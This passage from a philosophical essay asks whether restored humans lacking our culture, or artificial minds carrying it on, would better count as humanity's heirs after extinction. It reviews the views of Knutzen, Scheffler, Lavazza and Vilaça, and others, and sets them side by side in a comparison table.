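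The AI may also have finished humanity's projects while it waited. Knutzen accepts that if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile goal-directed projects, his argument would no longer give a reason to regret its extinction. If the AI's discoveries count as ours, little may be left for restored humans to do. If they don't, restored humans could still learn the answers from the AI and understand nature as well as if they had made the discoveries themselves, but they would miss the achievement of making them. The AI could withhold some answers, such as the proof of a theorem, from people who wanted to find them on their own, and this might be a kindness, but it would be monstrous to withhold a vaccine.

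Knutzen doesn't think that every unfinished task is a reason for humanity to continue. Justice requires us to feed the hungry as long as there are people, but he doesn't see this as a reason for there to be people. Hunger ended with the pandemic, and the AI wouldn't need to bring humans back in order to feed them.

### Human heirs and artificial heirs

The AI could restore humans without their culture. Suppose it raises the children but never gives them access to the library. After a few centuries, their descendants have their own languages, songs and gods, and know nothing about us. The AI could instead leave the genomes unused and build artificial minds that speak our languages, play Bach, argue about Shakespeare and continue our work in physics. Would our heirs be the humans or the artificial minds?

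In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose building artificial heirs if extinction is approaching slowly and nobody can stop it. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot companion can learn to replace her sick daughter if the girl dies. Such a robot would study a person's voice, posture, knowledge and affections, and receive the person's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells. Other robots could draw on human experience in general instead of replacing a particular person.

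One objection is that the robots might feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that robots without consciousness would keep only part of what is valuable about a world with humans. But they argue that such robots could still behave morally, as Klara does when she helps the girl by giving up a component she herself needs. They add that the robots might one day restart life, or speed up evolution until beings like humans existed again.

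The first reply is not very convincing, because Klara's sacrifice moves readers partly because the novel presents her as conscious. If she felt no loss in giving up the component, it would be much less clear why the sacrifice was admirable. On the second reply, the robots are valuable largely as possible restorers. With a vault of genomes, they wouldn't have to wait for evolution.

Lavazza and Vilaça also consider whether artificial heirs might think so differently from us that they would have no reason to want the role. They answer that keeping value in the world is good from anyone's point of view, and that humans don't choose the world they are born into either.

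Someone would also have to decide whom to copy, since there would probably be too few robots to replace billions of people. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to choose only the young, or to leave out criminals. They suggest using machine learning to help choose, and would favour rational robots that dislike harming others. The resulting society might be kinder than ours, but heirs without any aggression or envy would struggle to understand the feelings behind much of our history and most of our novels, whereas children grown from the preserved genomes would understand feelings such as jealousy without explanation.

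None of these philosophers compares the two kinds of heir directly, but their accounts suggest different answers:

| Account | Humans who know nothing of our culture | Artificial minds that carry on our culture |
|---|---|---|
| Frick | Mostly satisfied once they have art, science and a history of their own | Satisfied only if they truly have these abilities and don't have to be human |
| Scheffler | Human life continues, but most of what we valued is lost | Our values last, but without human generations |
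| Kaczmarek and Beard | Few past sacrifices benefit them | Many could, if the minds are able to benefit |
| Knutzen | They have to start science again | Science continues, if it doesn't have to be a human achievement |
| Finneron-Burns | Satisfied once they flourish and have a culture of their own | Not satisfied |
| Lavazza and Vilaça | Satisfied, because they are conscious and rational | Partly satisfied, or more fully if they are conscious |

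Scheffler suggests that people want a future in which they would still feel socially at home if they could somehow be there. If Ana arrived in the human town, people would recognize her as one of them, and she could eat with them and perhaps fall in love, but nobody would understand a word she said. The artificial minds would know her language, her religion and the jokes she grew up with, but she might never be sure whether they really found the jokes funny. Some people would feel more at home in the town and others among the machines.

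Consciousness probably matters more than bodies or culture. Knutzen compares a worthless project to a chain of lights that makes a beautiful pattern when nobody can see it. If the artificial minds experienced nothing, their concerts and discoveries might be just as worthless, and the humans who had never heard of Bach would be much better heirs. If the minds were conscious and loved the music, choosing between them and the humans would be far harder. Finneron-Burns would still choose the humans, because she thinks our kinship with other humans matters to us.

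The AI doesn't have to choose, because it could teach the children what it knows. If it had spent the ten thousand years playing Bach and doing physics because it cared about them, the children would be joining traditions that had never stopped. That would be closer to learning a language from a living speaker than to reviving a dead one from documents. But the traditions would have changed a great deal, and the AI would have made almost all of the changes, so the children would be its heirs at least as much as ours.
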